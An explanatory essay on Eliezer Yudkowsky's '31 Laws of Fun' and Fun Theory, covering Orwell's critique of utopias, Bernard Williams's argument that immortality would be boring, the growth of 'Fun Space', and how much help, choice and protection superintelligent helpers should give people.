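# Yudkowsky's "31 Laws of Fun" and the design of a world worth living in forever

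## The thirty-one laws and the problem they were written to solve

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) is a numbered list of advice for imagining a future in which people would like to live. Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posted it on 26 January 2009 as a summary of essays he had written over the previous six weeks. He calls their subject Fun Theory, the study of what would make life in a far better future enjoyable and worth having over very long times. He wrote the list because people who read about a utopia, or hear a sermon on heaven, tend to approve of the place but feel no wish to move there. He calls a good place that people would want to live in a eutopia, to distinguish it from a utopia that only sounds good.

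### Paradises with no takers

George Orwell, writing as John Freeman (1943), made the complaint at length in *Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun*, a Christmas essay for the left-wing weekly *Tribune*. In H. G. Wells's novels of the future, war, poverty, disease and overwork are gone. Orwell wrote that everyone wants to be rid of those things, yet hardly anyone wants to live in the world that results. Jonathan Swift was good at attacking human folly, but the creatures he invented as objects of admiration, the rational horses of *Gulliver's Travels*, are dull and passionless. Preachers who terrify a congregation with a detailed hell resort to words like "bliss" when they describe heaven. Purely sensual paradises are no more appealing. Voltaire gives a king and his mistress endless feasting, hunting and love-making, and Orwell asked who would not sicken of it within weeks.

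Orwell credited Dickens with portraying happiness convincingly. The Cratchit family enjoy their Christmas dinner because for once they have enough to eat. Orwell generalised that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast with something worse. Medieval and early modern labourers knew overwork and poverty, so their heaven offered rest and gold. Once bliss is permanent, there is nothing worse to contrast it with. Orwell compared utopian writers to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. He concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood and not try to describe the good society in detail.

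Yudkowsky accepts Orwell's evidence but resists his conclusion. In *Serious Stories* (2009) he argues that the brain has distinct circuits for positive and negative feedback, so pleasure need not depend on pain for its meaning. As evidence, he says he had never heard of people with congenital analgesia, who never feel physical pain, finding a shortage of pleasure unbearable. This evidence is thin, because such people can still suffer in other ways, as a reader pointed out in a later LessWrong discussion of the essay, so their lives do contain contrast. But Orwell's generalisation rests on literature alone, and a few centuries of authors could as easily have failed because of bad habits of imagination, which an author might correct.

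io9's *Would it be boring if we could live forever?* calls the prospect of boredom one of the most common objections to radical life extension. Erler, writing on Oxford's practical ethics blog, traces the version found in newspapers to the philosopher Bernard Williams. Yudkowsky's introduction to his essays, which PeerInfinity copied to the LessWrong wiki, describes critics using endless boredom as a "knockdown argument" against longer lifespans, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome people's present biological limits. He also had a more practical worry, that people may lose the motivation to work for a future worth living in if nobody can picture one.

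### From 2002 to 2009

Yudkowsky's first attempt at the subject was *Singularity Fun Theory*, dated 25 January 2002. "Singularity" here means the point at which minds much smarter than human ones begin to remake the world. In his writing, the most likely such mind is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. He asked whether eternal life would be boring, whether people would ever run out of fun, and whether "blissing out" one's pleasure centre might be the highest form of existence. That last option is usually called wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain, with no matching event in the person's life.

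Philosophers distinguish terminal values, things wanted for their own sake, from instrumental values, things wanted because they help to get something else. Someone who carries water from a well values the carrying instrumentally. A technology that met every need would remove all instrumental reasons for acting, so anything people still did would have to be worth doing for itself. If pleasure were the only terminal value, wireheading would be the efficient answer. Yudkowsky rejected that answer in 2002 and set out to show that a present-day human could understand at least one acceptable alternative. He proposed emotional involvement in an ever-growing supply of new problems.

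Yudkowsky closed the essay by telling authors that they still could not write a story set after the Singularity, at least not one that present-day readers would find fun. He reasoned that human emotions fit a hostile universe and that the inhabitants of a friendly one would need different emotions. Readers without those adjustments would find stories about our own world more moving. He added that this did not make the future dull.

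Yudkowsky returned to the subject in December 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he was posting almost daily. His posts there later became the founding material of the site LessWrong. According to the dates on LessWrong's *Fun Theory* page, the main run of essays began on 17 December with "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", and a guide to the whole sequence followed on 25 January 2009. He published the laws a day later, and they include advice for people who want to write the stories he had ruled out.

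He explained the change in *Serious Stories*. When he was younger, he had thought of a good AI as a safe genie that grants individual wishes. People in such a world could wish away any problem, so there would be no stories to tell about it. He later decided that even a safe genie was a bad idea, and that he might have realized this from the lack of stories. If he could not think of one story he would want to read about a world, perhaps that pointed to the reason he would not want to live there.

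This recollection does not quite match the 2002 text, where the obstacle was the reader's emotions and the future itself was fine. Some of the older view survives in laws 6, 14 and 24, where Yudkowsky names two routes to a good future and steers novelists away from the one that involves a deep change in what people are or feel. So the stories became possible partly because he now limited them to worlds whose inhabitants feel much as present-day readers do.

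### The list

Yudkowsky stripped out the background theory and kept what he called "compressed advice". Grouped by theme, with his own numbering, the laws come to this:

| Theme | Law | The advice in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Testing one's imagination | 1 | Picture a typical day for someone long used to the place, not the moment of hearing the good news. |
| | 2 | Leave out activities that people think they ought to enjoy but don't. |
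| | 25 | Dare to imagine a loud world; utopias are too concerned with avoiding fuss. |
| | 26 | If the inhabitants have no natural gaiety, look for a deep flaw. Hiring clowns won't mend it. |
| | 27 | Imagine a better world that would shock you at first and leave you out of place. |
| | 28 | Look for a better world that fits none of your existing ideals. |
| | 29 | If the place stays gloomy however much you brighten it, you are missing at least one major problem. |
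| Challenge and novelty | 3 | Clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges; don't abolish work. |
| | 4 | Supply new and preferably instructive experiences fast enough to stave off boredom. |
| | 5 | Let people grow smarter, quickly enough to make sense of their past and slowly enough to absorb the change. |
| | 7 | Treat boredom as the opposite of happiness, and ask what would excite people. |
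| Body and senses | 6 | Engage senses, bodies and brains fully, in surroundings more like the savanna than a windowless office, or else with bodies and brains remade for other surroundings. |
| The shape of a life | 8 | Each person's life should keep getting better. |
| | 9 | People should look forward to improvements without knowing exactly what they will be. |
| | 12 | Events should have lasting consequences. One splendid game after another is no life story. |
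| Doing things oneself | 10 | Ask what people could do with their own brains, bodies and tools they understand. |
| | 11 | Living there should make people stronger over time. |
| | 13 | People should steer their own lives, perhaps under stable rules that are the same for all, with no higher power arranging each life. |
| | 20 | Telling people truths they have not yet worked out does not always help them. |
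| Other people and stronger beings | 14 | Keep vastly superior minds off the humans' playing field, or change people so that they don't mind being unnecessary. |
| | 15 | Spare people from competing with billions of others; our ancestors lived in bands of about 50. |
| | 16 | Give people some real influence over the politics of their group, as those ancestors had. |
| | 21 | Don't reduce people's need for one another, for instance by supplying perfect artificial partners. |
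| | 22 | Where men's qualities and women's desires fail to match, or the reverse, nudge both until the problem is solvable. Don't abolish it at a stroke. |
| | 30 | Expect few victims to rescue; people can care about friends, truth, freedom and common projects. |
| | 31 | Find characters something to care about that is less awful than imminent mass death. |
| Dangerous or excessive options | 17 | Extra options can leave people worse off. |
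| | 18 | Don't surround people with huge, dangerous temptations that punish a single lapse of will. |
| | 19 | Don't smother people who have grown able to harm themselves unaided; put hard locks on dangerous options instead. |
| Altering minds, and pain | 23 | Change surroundings before minds, and prefer small mental changes to large ones. |
| | 24 | Make pleasure more abundant and remove the pain that destroys minds. Abolishing all pain is another path, but closed to fiction. |

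### Ways to catch a bad utopia

Law 1 gives the example of a tired, poor peasant who hears that in heaven nobody works and gold paves the streets. The news is wonderful, but "two months later it might not be so much fun". The peasant wrongly judges a whole existence by the moment of learning about it, and by needs he will no longer have once he arrives. Yudkowsky's remedy is to describe an ordinary day after the newcomer has settled in; LessWrong's summary of *Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun* suggests a day ten years on. That description would cover what the former peasant does after breakfast and why he cares how it turns out. "No more work" covers neither, because it removes an activity without replacing it.

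The hymn-singing heaven of law 2 fails for another reason. Believers are supposed to enjoy praying, so nobody can point out that an eternity of it sounds tedious. A commenter who had spent two years at Bible college objected that scripture doesn't promise such a heaven. The closing chapters of Revelation describe heaven mostly in symbols, and the hymns come earlier in the book, during the apocalypse. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky meant heaven as people commonly picture it. That seems fair, and the law holds either way, since it is a warning against filling a paradise with duties.

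Laws 25 and 26 come almost directly from Orwell. The remark about avoiding fuss was his verdict on Swift's horses, and Yudkowsky recognised himself in it. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009) he admits that his own serious proposals had been sober and safe, with everything voluntary and a volume control on anything that might wake the neighbours. These proposals repeated the peasant's mistake. He came to suspect that they were good news for a modern person in constant danger of death or injury, but less suited to the daily life of someone with little to fear.

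Law 27 rests on a thought experiment from the same essay, in which Benjamin Franklin is brought from the eighteenth century to the early twenty-first. He is probably clever and forward-looking enough to agree that life has improved overall, but Yudkowsky expects parts of it to disgust and frighten him, including some that are improvements. If the same pattern holds for our own future, a really better future should contain things that would horrify people now. An imagined world that is comfortable throughout probably just reflects its author's tastes.

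One commenter asked how anybody knows that the world has improved, and suggested that Franklin might be horrified because some things today are horrifying and his moral thinking was sounder than ours. A second reader argued that Franklin would recoil either from real evils, such as nuclear weapons, or from the lifting of old taboos, such as the one on gay marriage, and that only the second is progress. Someone replied that people who held those taboos probably counted them among their terminal values. In the best reply, a commenter conceded that not every change since Franklin's time has to be an improvement. It is enough that some are, and that a few of those would shock him at first, even if argument could eventually win him over.

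That rescues the advice, but in a weaker form than Yudkowsky's wording, which attributes Franklin's horror to improvement and "not because our world has gone wrong". The original doubter also argued that the clearest improvements, such as vaccines, are the least likely to disgust Franklin, while the changes that would shock him most are largely ones people still argue about. So shock is not a sign that a change is good, and Yudkowsky does not treat it as one. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non-sequiturs, and notes that the vast majority of possible changes lead towards disorder. The test can therefore give grounds for rejecting a utopia, but it cannot show that one is good.

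Law 28 moves from the author's comfort to the author's opinions. A libertarian who imagines either a paradise of non-interference or a nightmare of regulation can claim to have been right all along. Yudkowsky wants a third kind of world, better than ours but aligned with neither, and he tried to build one himself. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. One was a society without textbooks, where discussing science in public is as rude as giving away the end of a film. He had long cherished science as public knowledge, yet he found the resulting world more attractive than anything he had seriously proposed, and he began to wonder whether textbooks do spoil the fun. Law 28 treats this kind of change in an author's ideals as a sign of success. A sceptic could answer that people also talk themselves into bad ideas by dwelling on them, and the law offers no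 way to tell the two cases apart.

### Good stories and good lives

It is unclear whether the laws are meant for fiction or for real futures. Yudkowsky addresses them to "the would-be author or futurist", and LessWrong's 2013 rerun of the post summarizes it in one line that mentions only fiction. Some laws fit that description. Law 31 is about plots, and in it he sends anyone who wants to confront planet-sized dangers back to present-day real life. Others plainly concern real futures. In law 14, he writes that overshadowing by gods is bad in fiction "and probably in real life". Readers have disagreed on the question ever since. Alicorn's *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012) responds to the laws one by one, and she did not want anyone enforcing such a world on her. In a comment on that post, Vladimir Nesov argued that the laws were never a rulebook for an AI to impose, and he took them as training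 in spotting the flaws of proposed utopias.

An obvious objection to the mixture is that people love to read about lives they would hate to lead, as a commenter on the original post observed with *Romeo and Juliet* in mind. In the discussion of Alicorn's reply, another reader, taw, argued that a world war is a good way to resolve an international conflict in fiction, but in real life it is better to have trade negotiators haggle for months over a boring document. Taw also said that no literary utopia shows its citizens watching kitten videos, though any real utopia would give them hundreds of hours of such videos.

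Yudkowsky had conceded much of this before he wrote the laws. In *Serious Stories*, he noted that nearly every great story he could name was a tragedy, and wrote that "the best story and the best life will be produced by different criteria". He kept the comparison because stories in which everything goes right are painful to read, and he wondered whether a life like that would grate in the same way. He left open the possibilities that stories need only striving, without pain, and that the grating feeling is a quirk of the brain that people could delete. His step from story to life is therefore a hunch, not a developed argument. A world in which no story could happen may well be one in which nothing is at stake for anyone, but a gripping story is very little evidence that its setting is a good place to live.

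*Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, a later post on the blog Cold Takes, argues that utopias sound unappealing for reasons other than poor entertainment value. One of its examples is *Walden Two*, whose residents work about four hours a day at jobs they choose. The economist Robin Hanson had reservations about using fiction to argue over values at all, because he thought it leaves more room for sneaky persuasion than academic philosophy does. Yudkowsky replied in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009) that this underrates what fiction can do, but his own experience with the world without textbooks lends some support to Hanson's worry.

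He ends the laws with a warning on this point: picturing a much better world in detail can drain a person's feeling for the present one. His other caveats are lighter. The list is incomplete because he never got round to humour. He advises aspiring authors to read at least three books on writing and practise on easier settings first, and he assures them that their characters' lives will never become boringly easy so long as the characters can make trouble for each other. He jokes that satisfying all the laws at once is "left as an exercise to the reader", but this is a significant omission, because several of the laws conflict and he doesn't rank them. For example, people are supposed to plan their own futures (13) without knowing what improvements are coming (9). A good world should also keep terrible temptations away from them (18), but not stop them once they are strong enough to build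 the danger themselves (19).

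## Would an endless life run out of new things to do?

The best-known philosophical argument that an endless life would become boring is Bernard Williams's "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay on a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In Williams's telling, the heroine, Elina Makropulos, takes an elixir that stops her ageing at 42. Three centuries later everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought her choice was rational and that anyone who lived long enough would end up in her position.

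Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, break Williams's argument into steps. People have some desires, such as the desire for oxygen, only because they want to stay alive. Other desires, such as to see their children grow up or to finish a novel, give them a reason to stay alive, and Williams calls these categorical. He held that every categorical desire runs out in time, because the person either satisfies it or loses interest. Someone who lives for ever must then become intolerably bored or acquire completely different ones. New desires would prevent boredom, but Williams thought they would change the person's character so much that he or she has no reason now to want that future. Pereira and Timmerman support this claim with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A twenty-year-old who will otherwise die within five years can take a cure that gives sixty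 happy years, but with different tastes, friends and plans. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, has escaped boredom by changing in this way. He is a human mind running as software, and a program called his exoself gives him a new vocation at random intervals. He has written over three hundred comic operas, proved results in group theory and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. He has now carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Yudkowsky quotes the passage at the start of *Complex Novelty* (2008) and calls it utterly horrifying. Yudkowsky could see himself carving one table leg if it taught him something, but the 162,329th teaches Peer nothing new.

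Yudkowsky took the scene to imply that after some mathematics, a few operas and the mystery of consciousness, nothing better remains to be done. A reader objected that the exoself picks tasks at random, so the table legs may just have come up next. Another commenter added that Peer sees no value in exactly repeating an experience that someone has already had, and believes he has unlimited time and computing power. For someone with those beliefs, random sampling is a sensible way to cover everything eventually. So the novel gives little support to the idea that good activities run out. But it led Yudkowsky to ask how large Fun Space is, meaning all the activities that a given mind could find worth doing and that are neither trivial nor impossible for it.

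### How Fun Space grows

Someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube learns a lot by solving one, such as how a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces without changing the rest. Solving a second cube may still be fun, but the shock of meeting something so strange is gone. A larger or four-dimensional cube probably won't bring it back. An insight is valuable because it makes later problems easier, so Yudkowsky concludes that learning is fun but also "uses up fun".

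A smarter mind learns faster and so exhausts familiar challenges sooner, but it can also take on new ones. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on tasks that would bore a human, but they can't understand a Rubik's Cube at all. As people learn more or grow smarter, some problems become too easy for them, while others that were out of reach become merely very hard. For example, it is easier to invent group theory after solving the Cube. Judging by the number of ways each species has fun, Yudkowsky thinks the human Fun Space is larger than the chimpanzee's, and by more than the difference in brain size.

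In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that Fun Space seems to grow exponentially with a linear increase in intelligence. He was answering the fear that each small addition of fun would take an exponential increase in intelligence. His evidence was the single step from apes to humans, and he admitted that he lacked the mathematics to prove the claim. In 2008 he relied on a much weaker claim. The number of problems a brain can represent grows like 2 to the power N, where N is roughly the brain's size, but most of them are too easy or too hard, and many of the rest teach the same lesson. Even if Fun Space grew only like N squared, he argued, it would hold far more than a mind could get through in the time it could bear to spend at one level.

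An example with invented numbers, which are not Yudkowsky's, shows what this assumes. Suppose a mind at level N has N squared lessons open to it in total, starts at level 100, and rises one level a year. It begins with 10,000 lessons, the first rise opens 201 more, and later rises open more still. If it learns 150 lessons a year, it never runs out. But smarter minds learn faster, so suppose instead that it learns N squared divided by 50 lessons a year. In the first year it learns 200, just under the 201 that the first rise opens. By level 150 it is learning 450 a year while each rise opens about 300, and it runs out near level 180, some eighty years after it began. Each rise still opens new lessons, but they fill less and less of its year, and only a tenth of it by level 1,000.

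Growth like N squared is therefore enough only if Fun Space grows faster than learning does, and Yudkowsky gives no reason to expect that. Exponential growth would keep ahead of this particular learner, but he could not demonstrate that Fun Space grows exponentially.

A commenter on *Complex Novelty* raised the related worry that if people could copy insights from brain to brain, discovering an insight would be fun only if it were new to everybody. Ten minds that each learned 150 lessons a year and shared them all would get through 1,500 a year. On the same invented numbers, they would run out in the eighth year. They could refuse to share, but the commenter saw no true victory in learning something the slow way while pretending that a fast way doesn't exist.

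A mind also can't stay ahead by getting smarter faster, because Yudkowsky's fifth law limits the pace to what people can absorb. The law sets a minimum pace too because, as *Complex Novelty* explains, people who keep collecting knowledge need larger concepts to hold it together, or unrelated memories will overwhelm them. Yudkowsky expects people to leave each level of intelligence with nearly all of its Fun Space unexplored. He tries to kill every monster in a computer game, so he thought this was as much tragedy as an improved existence could need. All of this depends on there being ideas that no human brain can grasp. Yudkowsky believes such ideas exist, but reads Egan as believing they don't.

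Growth also leaves part of Williams's argument unanswered, because he doubted that anyone has reason to care about a future self with completely different desires. *Complex Novelty* does not discuss this, but Pereira and Timmerman collect several replies. Sophie-Grace Chappell argues that a person's projects overlap like the threads in a rope, so an unbroken series of them connects a person at thirty to the same person at a thousand. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. David Benatar points out that small children lack nearly all the desires they will have as adults, and that it would be absurd to say they have no reason to grow up. Benatar's reply is hard to refute, and it fits Yudkowsky's picture well, since a mind that outgrows the Rubik's Cube changes its desires as a growing child does.

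### The Busy Beaver argument

Fun Space might still collapse if there were only so many deep insights to find. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has used up the deep insights and then the shallow ones, until it has to take delight in learning that 845 times 109 is 92,105. He uses the Busy Beaver problem to argue that this need not happen.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a table of instructions with a fixed number of states. Some machines halt and others run for ever. The Busy Beaver number BB(N) is the most steps that any machine with N states, started on a blank tape, can take before halting. No program can compute BB(N) for every N, because we could then tell whether any machine halts by running it for BB(N) steps. If it hadn't halted by then, it never would. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell whether a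 machine halts for all machines.

When Yudkowsky wrote, mathematicians had proved the first four values: 1, 6, 21 and 107. They believed the fifth was 47,176,870 and knew that the sixth was at least about 2.5 × 10²⁸⁷⁹. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge confirmed the fifth value with a computer-checked proof. By the summer of 2025 a contributor had raised the lower bound for the sixth to a tower of twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on). The number of twos in that tower equals the value of another tower, which has 65,536 twos.

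The numbers grow faster than any sequence a program can compute. To Yudkowsky, this suggests that the record-holding machines keep showing new kinds of behaviour, since a compact rule that covered them all would make the numbers computable. With infinite time, an observer would find the record holder for every N, but could never be certain of having found it. Such an observer would have an endless sequence of insights that nobody could reduce to earlier ones.

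He calls this "suggestive" but not conclusive. Arguments of this type go back to Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof. They bear on fun only by loose analogy, and he considers them dangerous to use in debate. The observer would also need unlimited time, which people may have in Egan's novels but probably not in reality. He also concedes that a reader may see no adventure in studying slightly larger Turing machines forever. This last reservation is the most serious, because a machine's behaviour can be impossible to predict and still not be worth learning about. The commenter who worried about copied insights made the same point, seeing no difference between the nth irrelevant mathematical problem and the nth table leg.

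Ziesche and Yampolskiy ran into the same gap when they tried to formalise Fun Space in *Artificial Fun* (2016). They define a function that takes a mind and a string of information and returns true if that mind would have fun processing the string. There are infinitely many strings, but Ziesche and Yampolskiy say they cannot prove that the function is true for infinitely many of them. They consider it almost certain that infinite fun is not available to some human minds.

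### What counts as new

Applying Yudkowsky's fourth and seventh laws, on novelty and boredom, requires knowing which repetitions matter. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, but playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever would be dreadful, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time.

*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) sorts activities into three levels and argues that novelty matters at the middle one. Breathing and cell division are at the bottom. They vary so little that people cannot avoid repeating them, and more interesting activities depend on them. Thinking, including the habit of changing one's beliefs in response to evidence, is at the top. People do this all their lives, but it leaves room for an immense range of particular thoughts, and it is part of who they are. A physicist who grew tired of learning from observation and decided to believe whatever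 an internet forum said would gain nothing. Yudkowsky thinks people want novelty for its own sake, and at the middle level an activity is new if people can still learn something from it.

Yudkowsky illustrates the top level with a conscious chess program. Every game seems different to the program until it can watch its own code and sees the same routines run at every move. He admits to a small fear, which he calls unreasonable, that understanding intelligence would spoil all novelty for him in the same way. He answers that a mind able to edit itself could make itself immune to boredom with its own basic workings.

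A commenter proposed a simpler rule, that people don't get bored with something that is only a means to something else. Players don't tire of making Mario jump, because they jump to get somewhere. The rule also covers driving, which is complicated but doesn't have to bore a driver who wants to reach a destination. It is less useful for planning a world where people's needs are already met and fewer activities are a means to anything.

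The economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning by the same approach year after year, so long as it brings them money, status and sex. When they want novelty, such as a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it. Another reader replied that these lives probably vary more than they appear to from a distance, and that the same people would find a life as repetitive as a video game unbearable. That is plausible, but it shows only that they want variety, which need not teach them anything.

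Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that present-day boredom probably responds to cruder cues, such as predictability and perceived effort. He was describing how boredom should work in the long run. Hanson's examples therefore don't refute him, but he needs a reason why contented people should adopt his standard. One commenter contrasted people who can enjoy *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have each new *Final Fantasy*, and thought it would waste resources to push the second kind of fun on the first group. The fourth law leaves some room for the first group, since Yudkowsky wrote only that new experiences should "preferably" be instructive.

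### Pleasures that return

Interest in old pleasures can also recover. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* observed that strawberries eaten every six months may not be as good as the first time, but they don't obviously keep getting worse. The philosopher John Martin Fischer built a reply to Williams around such pleasures in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994).

Fischer complains that Williams writes as if an endless life had to consist of a single, endlessly absorbing activity. It could instead mix friendship, love, family, art, sport and intellectual work, any of which might become tedious alone. He also asks why an immortal life should be absorbing all the time, when people think mortal lives are well worth living despite long stretches of boredom or even pain. He then distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves from those people want to repeat. Someone who climbs Mount Whitney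 to overcome a fear of heights may be deeply satisfied and never want to climb it again. Good food, sex and music can satisfy completely and still leave a wish for more later. Fischer suspects that people who expect immortality to be boring are thinking only of the self-exhausting pleasures.

In Fischer's terms, learning from one's first Rubik's Cube is a self-exhausting pleasure, and Yudkowsky's estimates of Fun Space count only pleasures of this kind. If Fischer is right that many other pleasures are never used up, it matters much less whether Fun Space grows faster than people learn.

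Shelly Kagan doubts that such pleasures last. He imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art and finds the next one new but no longer engaging. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, argue against the claim that immortality must be boring. They think it absurd that, after some number of close relationships, one more would add nothing to a life. Christopher Belshaw suggests that bad memory could prevent boredom, since a twentieth *Hamlet* bores people only because they remember the other nineteen. Roy Perrett finds a life of endless forgetting "nauseating", since the person would keep losing track of any progress. Forgetting is also of little use to Yudkowsky, who wants minds to grow and to integrate what they have learned.

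Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's thesis, that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. *Holism, Particularity, and the Vividness of Life* (2022) also urges caution about Fischer's later work, arguing that if meaning belongs to a life as a whole, immortal lives would not be recognisably human.

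Fischer has since argued that living on could be worth choosing even if all one's projects ran out. In *Life Is Good*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, he compares such a life to a long flight with nothing to read but the in-flight magazine. The passengers are bored, but they would not prefer the plane to explode. He also borrows Thomas Nagel's thought experiment of choosing every Monday between another week of life and a painless death. Fischer would take the week every time, which he says is equivalent to choosing to live for ever. This holds only if he never changes his mind, but the weekly choice does weaken Gorman's point, because betting on one's own psychology is much less serious for someone who, like Elina, can stop than for someone who must commit to eternity in advance.

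## How much help, choice and protection people should have

People gain little from an endless supply of things to do if machines always do them first. In *High Challenge* (2008), Yudkowsky starts from the familiar prediction that machines will one day do all the work, even engineering. People who fear boredom can play computer games, but games also take effort, so programmers will write helpers for the hard parts. Soon it will seem simpler to make the games easy, and eventually players will just stare forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN".

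Yudkowsky describes computer games as "synthetic work" that people pay to do, so his third law calls for removing drudgery but keeping challenge. He makes an exception for goals where only the result matters. If an alien superintelligence offers a cure for cancer for thirty dollars, someone who has happily spent twenty years looking for one should take it, because a single patient's suffering outweighs any fun in the search. But such a goal is over once somebody reaches it, so it can't give lasting meaning to life. For that, Yudkowsky wants activities whose value depends on the course of events as well as the end state. A commenter objected that the end state already contains the course of events, because it includes people's memories. This objection works only if false memories are as good as true ones, and Yudkowsky cares whether a runner really ran the race, against real rivals and with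 a real chance of losing.

It is harder to say which tasks are drudgery. In *Fun Theory in EverQuest* (2018), a former player of the online game EverQuest recalls long journeys and tedious waits for a coveted pair of boots. The player thinks World of Warcraft lost some of the fun by removing such chores. The chores gave people reasons to deal with one another, and the boots showed effort and skill only because everyone had to earn them. The player admits that nostalgia may colour this account. A commenter on *High Challenge*, one of some ten million World of Warcraft players, had spent over a thousand hours in the game and enjoyed its clear goals and steady rewards. Tastes differ just as much over difficulty. Boyd (2026) observes in *Do Great Video Games Require Suffering?* that many players love the notoriously hard Dark Souls games and many others despise them.

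Yudkowsky also wants people to do more with their own abilities. According to LessWrong's summary of *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008), he thinks people feel alienated partly because they depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't make. He grants that civilisation needs specialists now, but suggests a richer one could reverse the trend. A reader of the summary asked who would want to make their own tools when they could buy perfect ones and get on with their lives. Alicorn adds that hunter-gatherers also ate food that others had caught and listened to music that others played. She might want to play the flute now and wait until "century seventeen" to whittle one.

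Another commenter, AdeleneDawner, suggested that people could keep the tools they already have and make only the new ones themselves. That would spare Alicorn the fifty years she expected to spend eating bugs while she worked out how to fire a cooking pot. But it doesn't address Alicorn's defence of gifts and specialisation. People who made everything for themselves would also need one another less, which Yudkowsky warns against in law 21.

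### Help that leaves the outcome open

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky describes two ways a much stronger helper can harm the people it helps. People who are sure of help may stop trying, as some children of very rich parents do. Even if they keep trying, help can cut the link between what they do and what happens to them.

His example of the second danger is an AI whose goal is for a worker to have at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. If the AI would have made up any shortfall, she would have had $1,000,000 even if she had done nothing, though she seems to have made 99.975 per cent of it herself. A second AI gives her $1,000,000 regardless of what she earns, so she ends up with $1,999,750. The second AI interferes less, even though it gives 4,000 times as much money, because every dollar she earns still makes her a dollar richer.

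Yudkowsky noticed that if the second AI had given the same million because it wanted her to end up with exactly $1,999,750, her efforts would again make no difference. This is awkward because the worth of a gift then seems to depend on the giver's private reasoning. A commenter suggested the simpler test of asking what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. That seems right, and it resolves most of the puzzle.

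Yudkowsky proposes improving the rules of the world and then leaving people alone. Nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, as they might pray to a god, because people know that gravity doesn't adjust itself to individuals. They learn how it works and use it instead. He found a similar merit in courts that follow precedent, because predictable law lets people plan. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he imagines a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when nobody needs it.

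A reader doubted that a rule for keeping people from ruin without pampering them could be as simple as the equation for gravity. Applying the rule might require an intelligence, and people could end up living under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that rules need only be predictable to humans. A judge's reasoning is far more complicated than the equations of electromagnetism, yet people can often predict it because they reason in similar ways to the judge. He thought modern legal systems weren't predictable even in this sense, and wanted the constitution to limit the law to what one person could read in a month.

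Another problem with Yudkowsky's scheme is that a superintelligence that could foresee everybody's life under every possible set of rules would be choosing those lives when it chose the rules, much like the AI that aimed at exactly $1,999,750. To leave the outcomes open, it would have to ignore some of what it could foresee, including disasters. Yudkowsky offers the scheme only as a minimum that any better proposal should match.

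### Living beside stronger minds

The best-known utopia in science fiction is probably the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. Its people are healthy and beautiful and live for about four hundred years, while superintelligences called Minds run their ships and habitats. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Aslan defeats the White Witch, and the four children who are supposed to be the heroes are "just along for the ride". Banks writes that the only desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself is the urge not to feel useless, so it does good works in less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky objects that the Minds could do this work better and faster, which leaves the humans with token roles.

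Yudkowsky has no objection to people becoming Minds themselves, but he wants those now alive to grow gradually and to decide for themselves what greater beings to create. He also wants the first superintelligence to lack consciousness if possible, since creating a new kind of conscious being is a huge step that nobody can undo. A commenter objected to the gradual pace because, among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind at once. If others allow it, that person overshadows them, but if they forbid it, they are limiting one person's intelligence because the rest aren't ready, which the commenter called "an odd moral stance". Yudkowsky's law protects the majority from being overshadowed by holding back people who want to advance faster.

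It is also unclear how many people would mind. In *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, Jacobs (2009) quotes an interview in which Banks calls the Culture his "secular heaven" and says he would love to live there, though he adds that he hasn't asked a cross-section of humanity. A commenter on *High Challenge* remembered a man in the novels who waits tables in a café because he enjoys serving people, even though machines could do the job. Being useful to his equals seems to be enough for him.

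Laws 15 and 16 concern the scale of modern society, in which people have too many rivals and too little say. Alicorn makes the fair point that these state a problem and are not laws. *Fun Theory in EverQuest* describes a small-scale solution. A server held about 2,000 players, but they adventured in groups of at most six, and even large projects rarely needed more than fifty. Group leaders had few powers, and anyone could leave.

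### When an extra option does harm

In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why gaining an option can leave real people worse off, even though an ideally rational person could ignore it. Comparing options takes effort and can make a good one look worse, as when a luxury car seems slow beside a Ferrari and inefficient beside a Prius. People also feel a loss 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain, so someone who picks one dessert from fourteen may regret missing the other thirteen.

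The dessert argument can't be taken literally. If each rejected dessert counted as a full loss, choosing between two equally good ones would bring a gain of 1 and a loss of at least 2, so the diner would be better off with no choice. People must feel these losses much less than real ones, and only experiments can show whether they matter.

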